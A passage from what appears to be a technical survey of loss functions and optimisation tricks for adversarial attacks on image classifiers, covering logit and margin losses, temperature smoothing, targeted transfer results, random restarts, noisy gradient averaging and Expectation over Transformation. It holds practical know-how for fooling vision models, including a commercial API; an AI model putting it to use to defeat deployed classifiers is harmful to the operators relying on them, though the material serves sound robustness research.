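The logit loss can fail because it ignores the other classes' logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes z_t but not the probabilities or the margin. In the linear example, the target class has the logit 3·x1 + 4·x2 - 5 and the original class has 0. Subtracting 4·x2 from both gives 3·x1 - 5 and -4·x2 without changing the model's predictions. An attack on the logit loss now moves only along x1. With a budget of 1.5, it ends at (1.5, 0), where the margin is -0.5, so it fails. An attack on the margin still ends at (0.9, 1.2), where the margin is 2.5.

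Something similar may happen on real networks. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that long runs with the logit loss also raised the logits of other classes considerably. In a benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the logit attack succeeded on only 57.2% of images on the network that supplied its gradients, while several other targeted attacks succeeded on 97% or more. An attacker who uses this loss should therefore also check the margin.

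A loss without a lower limit can also outweigh other terms. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similar features in the whole image and in a crop of it. This term is a cosine and can't exceed 1, whereas the logit loss can fall indefinitely. The paper attributes the small gain from combining them to this mismatch. For gradient descent, though, the slopes matter more than the values. The logit loss keeps its full slope after the attack succeeds, so the cosine term never has much influence. It would have more with cross-entropy, whose slope shrinks after success, much as a distance term has more influence on the hinge's plateau.

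### Smoothing the outer maximum

Another option is to round off the hinge's corner. At κ = 0, softplus replaces max(-m, 0) with log(1 + e^(-m)). With two classes, this is the targeted cross-entropy from earlier, -log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the wanted class. Smoothing replaces the plateau with a slope that is never exactly zero. The slope with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is close to e^(-m) once m is large, so each further unit of margin then divides it by about 2.7.

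Adding a temperature T slows the fading. The loss becomes T·log(1 + e^(-m/T)), and its slope with respect to the margin m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^(m/T)). The table lists this magnitude.

| Loss | m = -5 | m = 2.5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, κ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge, κ = 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, T = 1 | 0.99 | 0.076 | 0.00005 |
| Softplus, T = 5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Softplus, T = 20 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
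| Unclipped margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss approaches the hinge as T approaches zero. As T grows, the slope approaches one half at every margin, so the loss behaves like half the unclipped margin. Most attackers get the same effect by dividing the logits by T and computing cross-entropy. This omits the factor T in front of the loss, so the slopes at m = 10 are only 0.024 for T = 5 and 0.019 for T = 20. Attacks that use plain gradient steps need a larger step size to compensate, but attacks that use sign or normalised steps don't.

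This change to the loss lets an attack that has already succeeded gain more margin, whereas the division by T used against defensive distillation helped the attack succeed in the first place.

### Smoothing the inner maximum

The margin itself contains a maximum over the rival classes, so its gradient jumps whenever a different rival becomes the highest-scoring one. Suppose the linear example has a second rival, over which the wanted class has the margin 3·x1 - 4·x2 - 5. Normalised steps of 0.3 from the origin then alternate between the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, -0.8), because each step raises the margin over one rival and lowers it over the other. The attack moves only 0.18 along x1 per step and needs ten steps to make both margins positive.

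Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, had trouble with such jumps in the adversarial training method mentioned earlier. They replaced the maximum with log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For a targeted attack, the resulting soft logit margin is

m_s = z_t - log(Σ e^(z_i)), summed over all i ≠ t

Its gradient depends on every rival. Two tied rivals each get a weight of 0.5, and if one leads by 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. In the two-rival example, the gradient at the origin is (3, 0), and the attack beats both rivals in six steps.

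Log-sum-exp removes the jumps between rivals but not the plateau. If the outer clip stays, the loss is still flat wherever m_s is at least κ. Ding and colleagues show that, with K classes, the soft margin differs from the true margin by at most log(K - 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

The direction of that difference depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the soft margin is never higher than the true one, so a positive soft margin guarantees success. In an untargeted attack, the sum runs over the wrong classes, and the soft margin can be positive before the attack succeeds. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class the logit 2 and every wrong class the logit 0. The true margin is -2, but the soft margin is about 0.2, so a hinge on the soft margin with κ = 0 is already flat although the model still answers correctly. With K classes, setting κ to at least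 log(K - 1) prevents this.

Smoothing both maxima gives cross-entropy for any number of classes, since -log p_t = log(1 + e^(-m_s)). Ding and colleagues also prove that the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the soft-margin loss multiplied by a positive number, which is 1 - p_t for a targeted attack. The two gradients therefore always point in the same direction.

### Results from targeted transfer attacks

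Untargeted attacks transfer fairly often from the source model, which supplies the gradients, to a second model, but getting the second model to output a chosen class is much harder. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) attributed part of this difficulty to cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds on the source model.

They replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

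d = arccosh(1 + 2·‖u - v‖² / ((1 - ‖u‖²)·(1 - ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the logit vector divided by the sum of its absolute values, and v has an entry just below 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. This kind of distance grows very fast near the surface of the unit ball, where v lies, so the gradient grows as the attack approaches its target. A second term, called a triplet loss, pushes the input away from its original class.

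Li and colleagues attacked ensembles of five ImageNet networks for 20 iterations, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and tested the results on a sixth network. The average success rate was 29.1% with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with both new terms. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on similar ensembles. After 20 iterations, cross-entropy reached 51.6% and the combined loss 56.8%, but after 100 iterations cross-entropy was ahead, with 87.7% against 84.4%. The logit loss reached 88.1% after 100 iterations, hardly better than cross-entropy.

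The choice of loss matters more when the attacker has only one source model. With ResNet-50 as the source and 300 iterations, Zhao and colleagues' attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded on 42.6% of images with cross-entropy, 54.7% with the Poincaré and triplet terms, and 72.5% with the logit loss. All three attacks used sign steps and momentum, smoothed the gradients, and randomly resized and padded the image at each step.

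Weng and colleagues then looked at the margin during such attacks, using 50 adversarial images made on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly and levelled off, at about 10 in their example. Under the logit loss it kept rising. They proposed three corrections to keep it growing:

- **Temperature.** Divide all logits by a constant T before the softmax.
- **Margin.** Divide them by the current gap between the two highest logits.
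- **Angle.** Drop cross-entropy and maximise the cosine between the features that enter the network's last layer and the weights that this layer uses for the target class.

The table shows their success rates in percent on DenseNet-121, averaged over five runs on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and sign steps of 2/255.

| Loss | ResNet-50 source, 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations | VGG-16 source, 300 iterations |
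|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| Poincaré and triplet | 27.9 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 13.9 |
| Temperature, T = 5 | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 | 7.8 |
| Temperature, T = 20 | 30.4 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 13.8 |
| Margin | 33.3 | 65.8 | 76.5 | 14.5 |
| Angle | 38.9 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 0.5 |
| T = 5 and angle | 34.5 | 74.3 | 82.4 | 2.3 |

With ResNet-50 as the source, most of the losses perform similarly after 20 iterations but very differently after 300. Cross-entropy gains only 2.5 points in the last 200 iterations, while the logit loss gains almost eight. Most of this difference doesn't show up in an evaluation that stops at 20 iterations, as Li and colleagues' did.

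No correction is best for both source models. The angle correction works well from ResNet-50 but fails almost completely from VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues do not explain why. T = 5 is also a poor choice for VGG-16. The margin correction works well from both and has no constant to tune, so it is a sensible default, but it does poorly on unlikely targets. When the target was the class the model ranked last for the original image, it succeeded on 23.0% of images, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 62.5% for T = 10.

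The margin correction is the rescaling in Yu and Xu's MIFPE with MIFPE's constant set to 1. As in MIFPE, the gradient computation should treat the divisor as a constant. Otherwise the correction creates a new plateau. With two classes, the rescaled margin is m/m = 1 wherever the attack has succeeded, so the loss is constant and its gradient is exactly zero. Treating the divisor as a constant gives a slope of about 0.27/m after success, which shrinks far more slowly than e^(-m) as m grows.

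How cross-entropy compares with the logit loss also depends on which target class the test uses. Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy did better, 89.9% to 83.8%, when the target was already the second most likely class, but worse, 25.1% to 52.8%, when it was the least likely. Weng and colleagues repeated the test and got nearly the same numbers for the logit loss, but only 77.4% and 7.0% for cross-entropy. The cross-entropy attack evidently differed between the two studies, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

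The logit loss also did better than cross-entropy against a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision. Zhao and colleagues sent it 100 adversarial images, and the target class appeared among the returned labels for 18 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. In Weng and colleagues' version of the test, the logit loss succeeded on 16 images and T = 5 on 15, a difference too small to rank them.

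### Does the vanishing gradient explain the results?

The gradient's size alone can't explain why cross-entropy falls behind at T = 1. Zhao and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both trace its weakness to its shrinking gradient, but their attacks take sign steps, which ignore the gradient's size. Weng and colleagues themselves use this fact to explain why T = 5 and T = 10 often perform alike, and why cross-entropy with a very large T behaves like the logit loss even though its gradient is T times smaller. On DenseNet-121, cross-entropy with T = 100 reached 72.3%, against 71.8% for the logit loss.

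Momentum could make gradient size matter again, unless the program normalises each gradient first, as the method of Dong and colleagues does. Without normalisation, early gradients dominate. With no decay, it takes 200,000 gradients of size 0.00005 to cancel ten earlier gradients of size 1 that point the opposite way, and until then the attack keeps pushing in its original direction.

Li and colleagues do blame momentum, but for a different reason. They argue that dividing by the gradient's size gives weak late gradients too much influence, after which the accumulated vector hardly changes direction, a problem they call noise curing. On ten images, successive perturbations were indeed more alike under cross-entropy than under the Poincaré distance. However, their algorithm omits the division in the standard momentum formula. Their comparison therefore seems to change both the momentum rule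 and the loss, so it can't show which change helped.

Zhao and colleagues ran one test without momentum because it hurt performance when perturbations had no size limit. When attacks in this test were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy succeeded on 69.3% of images and the logit loss on 84.1%. If these attacks used sign steps like the others in the paper, neither the gradient's size nor momentum can explain the gap.

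Rounding is also an unlikely explanation. In 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds the weight 1 - p_t to zero only at a lead of about 17, and at a lead of 10 it changes the weight by roughly 0.1%. It is therefore unlikely to stop a typical attack at 10, though some images may have much larger margins than the average. Rounding could matter more at T = 0.5, which doubles the margin inside the softmax. That setting reached only 19.5% on DenseNet-121.

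The temperature also changes the direction of the gradient, because cross-entropy weights each rival class by its softmax probability. Take two rivals whose logits are 10 and 15 below the target's. The nearer one counts 148 times as much as the other at T = 1, 2.7 times as much at T = 5, and only 1.3 times as much at T = 20. Raising the temperature therefore shifts the attack from the nearest rival to all of them almost equally. Weng and colleagues show that at very high T the gradient terms that lower the rivals' logits nearly cancel, because the last layer's weights sum to almost zero over the classes. This leaves only the term that raises the target's logit, as in the logit loss.

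This would explain why temperature matters with sign steps. It also implies that temperature shouldn't matter with only two classes, because there is just one rival class. In the two-class linear example, the gradient lies along (3, 4) at every T, so temperature doesn't change the path of an attack with normalised steps.

The gradient's direction also explains two of Weng and colleagues' measurements better than its size does. After the margin levelled off under cross-entropy, the logits of the target and its rivals fell together, so the attack was still moving the input. It couldn't have done that on a true plateau with plain sign steps. The margin also levelled off under the Poincaré loss, even though Li and colleagues had found that this loss's gradient grows slightly during an attack. The loss divides the logits by their total size, so doubling them all doubles the margin but leaves the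 loss unchanged. Its gradient therefore doesn't steer the attack toward enlarging the margin in that way.

Zhao and colleagues instead suspect that the Poincaré loss does poorly on mixed ensembles because its growing gradients make the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. But sign steps have a fixed size, and they found in their own tests that changing the step size made little difference.

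The explanation based on direction is also incomplete. The gradients of cross-entropy and the soft margin point in the same direction, so small enough steps along the cross-entropy gradient should keep raising the soft margin. Large steps on a curved network or gradients from randomly resized copies of the image might prevent this. A direct test would compare cross-entropy with the unclipped soft margin, using sign steps, no momentum and the same random image changes. In exact arithmetic the two attacks would be identical, so any gap between them would come from rounding. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues report such a test.

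The success rates and the levelling of the margin were measured, but the claim that a larger margin causes better transfer is an inference. The angle correction gives some reason to doubt it. This loss uses a cosine, which ignores the length of the feature vector, so it doesn't reward a margin that comes from longer features. Yet attacks using it transferred from ResNet-50 as well as those using the temperature correction.

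Gradient size may still matter in other kinds of attack. Weng and colleagues also trained generators, which are networks that produce a perturbation in a single pass. Dividing the logits by 5 raised the average success rate on four unseen models from 76.0% to 90.2%. The argument about sign steps doesn't apply here, because training a generator updates its weights instead of taking sign steps on pixels.

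### What newer attacks add

Since 2023, changes to the images or features have produced larger gains than changes to the loss. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) kept Weng and colleagues' margin correction fixed and varied the random transformation applied to the image before each gradient computation. They generated the attacks on ResNet-50 over 900 iterations and tested them on 14 other models. With no transformation, the average success rate was 0.8%. Random resizing and padding raised it to 22.4%, and a combination of rescaling, colour changes and separate treatment of image blocks raised it to 83.0%. A better loss therefore helps little if the perturbation fits only the source model.

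Liu and colleagues also checked whether gradient size predicts transfer. Within a single type of transformation, stronger settings often gave both larger gradients and better transfer, but the correlation across types was weak. Gradient size may therefore be a rough guide to tuning one method, but an attacker can't use it to choose between methods.

When the transformation is already strong, the choice between losses matters less. Weng and colleagues replaced the logit loss with cross-entropy at T = 5 in an attack that projects the image onto three-dimensional objects. The average success rate over nine other models rose by one to four points, depending on the source model.

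Wang and colleagues compared several targeted attacks under the same settings, with ResNet-50 as the source model and 300 iterations. The last column below shows the average over the 12 models other than the source, calculated from their figures. Five of those 12 have defences, and most of the attacks failed almost completely on four of the five.

| Attack | Success on the source, % | Average on the other 12, % |
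|---|---|---|
| Poincaré and triplet | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Logit | 57.2 | 11.2 |
| Logit Margin | 56.5 | 11.0 |
| Feature fine-tuning | 97.3 | 6.3 |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1 | 32.4 |

Clean feature mixup, which randomly mixes the network's internal features for the adversarial image with those of ordinary images, clearly performs best. Feature fine-tuning transfers less well than either logit-based loss, and so does the Poincaré attack, which Wang and colleagues also count as a feature method even though its loss uses the logits. Their figures therefore don't support their conclusion that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the logits. The success rates are much lower than in the earlier studies, probably because the default attack in this benchmark uses momentum without random resizing.

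Some recent attacks still use the logit loss as a component. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, a 2025 paper on aerial and satellite images, combines it with a penalty on abrupt changes between pixels and cites softmax saturation as the reason for avoiding cross-entropy. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes the result of a finished logit attack. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the source, this raised success on Inception-v3 from 26.1% to 34.2%.

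*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient* (2025) deliberately disturbs the targeted attack with gradients from an untargeted one, and also pushes the input away from the strongest other classes. It reports success rates 16.1% higher than those of earlier attacks that also use competition between classes. Zhao and colleagues had suggested that suppressing other classes hinders the attack, so this result is some evidence that how an attack treats those classes matters more than whether it ignores them.

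## Random restarts and injected noise

An attacker can also try to escape a flat region by adding randomness instead of changing the loss. A random restart runs the whole attack again from another starting point. Step noise randomly shifts the input after every update. Gradient averaging replaces the input's gradient with the mean of the gradients at several noisy copies of the input. Restarts and averaging have exposed many models that looked robust only because attacks stalled before succeeding. Once a hinge is satisfied, however, using either method instead of increasing κ wastes computation.

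### How many restarts it takes

Suppose that a share p of the allowed region is flat and unsuccessful, and that each run starts at a uniformly random point. The probability that k independent starts all land on the flat part, so that no run makes any progress, is p^k. With p = 0.9, this is about 0.35 for ten starts, and getting it below 5% takes 29. With p = 0.99, it takes 299. These figures are optimistic, because a run that starts with a usable gradient may still fail. If p = 1, restarts cannot help.

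Suppose the logits of the linear example are multiplied by 100, and the attack uses untargeted cross-entropy, sign steps and a Euclidean budget of 1.5. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient is zero wherever the unscaled margin is below about -1.03, which is 82% of the allowed disc. Another 11% of the disc is already past the decision boundary, and the remaining 7% has a gradient that leads across it. One random start therefore succeeds about 18% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds about 86% of the time.

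Random restarts are less effective in high dimensions than the two-dimensional example suggests. If we add 3,070 coordinates that don't affect the margin, the input is as large as a CIFAR-10 image. A random point in the allowed region then lies almost exactly 1.5 from the original, but typically only about 0.03 of that is along the gradient of the margin. The random start changes the margin by about 0.14, but the attack needs a change of about 4 to reach a usable gradient, so p is 1 for practical purposes.

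On the plateau of a hinge with κ = 0, every start has already succeeded, so restarts can only help an attacker who wants a larger margin. With steps of 0.3 in the two-dimensional example, most runs stop at their first point past the boundary, with a margin between 0 and 1.5. The best of ten runs usually has a margin between 1 and 2, while a single run with the unclipped loss reaches a margin of 2.5.

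### Choosing the starting points

For their Euclidean smallest-perturbation attack, Carlini and Wagner draw starting points uniformly from a ball around the original input. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest successful input so far. They wanted to avoid poor local minima, but shrinking the ball as the attack improves also keeps more starting points off the hinge's plateau. In the linear example, about 15% of the disc lies on the plateau when the best distance so far is 1.7. When that distance reaches the true minimum of 1, almost every run starts where the hinge has its full gradient. Carlini and Wagner's description of the Euclidean attack includes random restarts, although Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) write in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that the original paper didn't apply them.

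An attack usually draws its starting points from the whole allowed region and counts an input as robust only if every run fails. When the total number of gradient computations is fixed, more restarts mean shorter runs. In *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) divided 2,000 model evaluations per image between restarts and iterations, and found that the division mattered considerably. Plain PGD did best in the range from 5 restarts of 400 iterations each to 100 restarts of 20 iterations each.

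Recent papers often use only a few restarts as a check. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts raised attack success on image models without changing the models' ranking. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), five starts lowered the success rates of reinforcement-learning policies by 3 to 8 points compared with one start.

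*MemLoss* (2025) treats the small effect of extra restarts as evidence that nothing is wrong with the gradients. This evidence is weak because every restart uses the same loss, including whatever is wrong with it. A small effect only shows that the starting point isn't the main problem. On the Adv-Interp model mentioned earlier, 100 restarts barely lowered robust accuracy, but AutoAttack cut it roughly in half.

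Tashiro and colleagues choose starts by their effect on the model's output. Their output-diversified initialisation draws a random weight between -1 and 1 for each class and takes two gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the logits. The ordinary attack then begins from there. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the logits of different starts were 6.41 apart on average, compared with 0.38 for uniformly random starts. The low figure fits the calculation with 3,070 extra coordinates, where a random start hardly changes the margin.

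The method can also escape saturation because it uses the logits directly. In the linear example with logits multiplied by 100, the gradient of the weighted sum points either straight towards the boundary or away from it. Two steps of length 0.75 towards the boundary end at (0.9, 1.2), where the attack has succeeded. Half the starts therefore succeed before the main attack begins, regardless of how many irrelevant coordinates the input has.

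On real models the gains were smaller. Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start at equal computing cost, with 20 restarts of PGD and 10 of the Carlini and Wagner attack:

| Model | PGD accuracy, uniform starts | PGD accuracy, diversified | Carlini and Wagner distance, random starts | Distance, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
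| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

The saving in computation is more impressive than the change in accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result used 20 restarts of 20 steps, or 400 gradient computations per image, while an earlier, carefully tuned PGD attack had used up to 180,000 to reach 44.51%.

### What logit pairing showed about restarts

Logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to two paired inputs. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced a clean version, which pairs ordinary images, and an adversarial version, which pairs an image with an attacked copy of itself. The paper reported state-of-the-art accuracy under attack for the adversarial version. It also proposed logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

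Later that year, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues re-tested these methods with much longer attacks in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They trained MNIST models and attacked 1,000 test images with an L∞ budget of 76.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, where small steps have length 2.55 and large steps have length 50.

| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
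|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

For logit squeezing, better step settings account for about half of the fall in accuracy and restarts for the other half. Restarts had much less effect on the last two models, but still lowered accuracy by nearly five percentage points. A released adversarial logit pairing model for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, was far less robust. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

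Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs for individual images. They marked the loss -ln(0.1), above which a ten-class model must be wrong, because the true class has a probability below 10% and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, only rare starting points led to a loss above that mark. If one start in 10,000 works for an image, 10,000 random starts will all fail 37% of the time, so even the 5.0% for logit squeezing may be too high.

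The obstacle here was a distorted loss surface with many local maxima, not a region where the loss was exactly constant. Mosbach and colleagues used cross-entropy and don't report whether the attack would have needed fewer starts with another loss. Another loss would have been worth trying, since the attack took up to two million gradient computations per image.

### Noise added at each step

If the attacker adds noise to the input after each update, the input takes a random walk wherever the gradient is zero. On the plateau of a satisfied hinge, this walk is as likely to lower the margin as to raise it. The gradient pushes the input back whenever it leaves the plateau, so over a long run with small steps, its positions spread roughly evenly over the part of the plateau within the budget. In the linear example with κ = 0 and a budget of 1.5, the average margin over this region is about 1.0,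 no better than the margin at which the earlier hinge attack stopped. Saving the point with the largest margin would give a better result, but only through random search.

Random search is slow on images. After n random steps of length α, the input has moved about α·√(n/d) along any given direction, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so about 3,000 random steps move it as far along the margin's gradient as a single step in that direction.

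### Averaging noisy gradients smooths the hinge

Gradient averaging is more useful because it recovers a direction. Let u = κ - m be the violation, the amount by which the margin falls short of κ. The shifted hinge is then max(u, 0), with its plateau where u is at most 0. Suppose that noise adds σ·Z to u, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ. The noisy hinge is positive only if Z exceeds -u/σ, so its average is

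E[max(u + σZ, 0)] = u·P(Z > -u/σ) + σ·∫ z·φ(z) dz, with the integral over z > -u/σ

By symmetry, the probability is Φ(u/σ). The integral equals φ(u/σ), because the derivative of -φ(z) is z·φ(z). The averaged hinge is therefore

u·Φ(u/σ) + σ·φ(u/σ)

The derivative with respect to u is Φ(u/σ), because the other two terms, (u/σ)·φ(u/σ) and -(u/σ)·φ(u/σ), cancel. This slope is the probability that a noisy copy lies off the plateau.

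An attack that averages enough noisy gradients thus descends a smoothed hinge. Like softplus, the smoothed hinge has no exactly flat part, though its slope fades faster inside the plateau. But a program averages a finite number of copies, and if all of them land on the plateau, the average is still exactly zero:

| Depth inside the plateau | Slope of the averaged hinge | Chance that 20 copies include a non-zero gradient | Average number of copies until the first one |
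|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Almost 100% | 2 |
| σ | 0.159 | 97% | 6 |
| 2σ | 0.023 | 37% | 44 |
| 3σ | 0.0013 | 3% | 741 |

Attackers usually add noise to the input, not to the margin. If each coordinate of the linear example gets independent noise with standard deviation s, the margin changes by 3s·Z1 + 4s·Z2, which has standard deviation 5s. In general, the standard deviation of the change is s times the length of ∇m, as long as the margin is nearly linear over the range of the noise.

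The hinge attack that froze at (0.72, 0.96) has a margin of 1 there. Input noise of 0.1 gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.5, so this point is two standard deviations inside the plateau. With 20 noisy copies per step, the attack has only a 37% chance of moving at each step. When it does move, a normalised step of 0.3 takes it to (0.9, 1.2), the best point in the budget. This takes 2.7 steps on average, or about 54 gradient computations, whereas an attack on the unclipped margin needs only one.

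More noise would help here because the example is exactly linear, but on a real network distant copies may have misleading gradients. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) found that the attack weakened when the noise was either too small or too large, and settled on 0.05 for normalised images. The paper also proves a bound on the sampling error, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies, but the bound applies to the value of the loss, not its gradient. Two σ inside the plateau, the averaged hinge is only 0.0085σ above zero. If every copy lands on the plateau, the estimated loss of zero is therefore nearly right, but the estimated gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction.

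### Tests of averaging on stalled attacks

Eustratiadis and colleagues designed their method for models with jagged loss surfaces, where the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the slope around it. At each PGD step, they averaged the gradients at 16 noisy copies of the input. Against k-winners-take-all, the jagged defence discussed earlier, ten plain steps reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 58.0%, while ten averaged steps reduced it to 33.1%. Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, because 100 plain steps still left accuracy at 48.2%, with 100 gradient computations compared with 160 for the averaged attack.

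Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues found that attack success on MNIST kept rising until they averaged gradients over about 500 noisy copies of the input per step, which takes too much computation for routine tests. Their attack instead computes one noisy gradient per step and combines it with gradients from earlier steps, giving less weight to those from distant points. It also adjusts the noise level as it runs. It matched PGD's success rate in 74% of PGD's running time.

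The benefit depended on the model. On one CIFAR-10 network with a jagged surface, the attack's success rate was 21.4% higher than PGD's. On a smoother network, it was only 0.2% higher, and the noise level shrank towards zero. With a hinge loss, the stored gradients would keep moving the input after it reached the plateau, much as momentum does.

The choice of loss is a simpler explanation for the study's most dramatic result. For a defence that restricts the network's hidden features, PGD left an accuracy of 27.1%, and the attack with stored noisy gradients left 0.0%. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, later attacked the same defence with Auto-PGD and found that it has unusually large logits. Accuracy was 19.12% under attack with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.10% with the unclipped margin after a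 single run of 100 iterations. A better loss can therefore break such a model as averaging does, with about a twentieth of the 2,000 evaluations.

### Noise inside the attack loss

The same 2021 paper proposes a loss called Jitter, which adds noise to the model's output instead of its input. Jitter divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by 10 and applies softmax. It then adds Gaussian noise and measures the Euclidean distance to a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, which the attack tries to increase. Because the noise changes how much each wrong class counts at each step, the attack explores more of them. The noise does not smooth a hinge, because the loss has no clip.

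The paper tests each part on a model with very small logits. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the model with 52.34% accuracy. Rescaling the logits lowered this to 18.29%, switching to Euclidean distance then lowered it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%. Rescaling therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, and noise for nearly all of the rest. The paper reports that noise doesn't help with cross-entropy, which depends only on the true class's output.

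Jitter reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy, the unclipped margin and DLR on all 19 CIFAR-10 models. Its lead over the next-best loss was 13.8 points on the model with small logits, which is an outlier, and the median lead was about half a point. Some of that half point may come from tuning the noise level separately for each model.

After the attack succeeds, Jitter divides the distance by the size of the perturbation, and the program accepts a new perturbation only if it also succeeds. This favours smaller perturbations. Their average Euclidean length was 0.19 with Jitter, compared with 0.52 with cross-entropy. Jitter helps attacks that stall before success, but an attacker who wants a large margin afterwards needs a different loss.

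### Averaging over a model's own randomness

Some models are random, for example because they rotate or blur each image at random before classifying it. The attacker then has to succeed on most random draws instead of one. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT) for this purpose. EOT maximises the average log-probability of the target class over a chosen distribution of transformations, with a penalty on visible changes. Each step samples new transformations and averages their gradients, which is valid because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018).

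Athalye and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, each designed to be classified as a chosen target class even after random rotation, rescaling, shifts, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target class for 96.4% of the random transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

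EOT averages gradients over the model's randomness at one input, while the method of Eustratiadis and colleagues averages them over neighbouring inputs. An attacker may want both against a randomised model with a jagged loss surface. For one such defence, SE-SNN, accuracy under attack was 46.6% with neither method, 39.5% with 16 EOT samples, 39.7% with 16 noisy copies and 21.3% with both. Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that more samples of one kind can't replace the other. But the combined attack computes 256 gradients per step, and they tested each method alone with at most 32 samples. A comparison with equal compute would need 256 samples for each method alone.

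With a hinge, the order of averaging matters. Suppose two random draws give margins of 3 and -1, and κ = 0. If the program averages the logits first and the same rival class leads in both draws, the margin is 1 and the hinge is flat, even though half the draws fail. If it averages the two hinge losses instead, the failing draw still contributes a gradient. With Gaussian noise on the margin and κ = 0, the slope of this averaged hinge equals the failure rate. The frozen input at (0.72, 0.96) fails about 2.3% of the time under input noise of 0.1, so little improvement is possible there.

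The unclipped margin avoids the problem because it keeps its gradient in either case. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) used it on averaged logits to attack a model that applies many random image transformations. The attack also changed how gradients pass through the network and used an optimiser with several momentum settings at once. The table shows accuracy in percent; Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

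| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| EOT with cross-entropy | 33.83 | 70.79 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | 29.91 | 6.34 |

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement to less variable gradient estimates. The new loss wasn't enough by itself. Imagenette accuracy was 51% with the new loss and gradient change but no momentum, and 23% with the new optimiser but neither of those changes.

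AutoAttack does badly on randomized models partly because its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. That is sensible for a fixed model, but a randomized one may classify the same input correctly on the next draw. A hinge loss with κ = 0 has the same weakness. Early stopping isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 77.34% when Sitawarin and colleagues counted as an error every image that the model misclassified at least once during the attack.

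The number of EOT samples per step also matters. For the random defence in *DRIFT* (2025), raising it from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples accounted for 6.34 of those points, so 20 samples were probably still too few.

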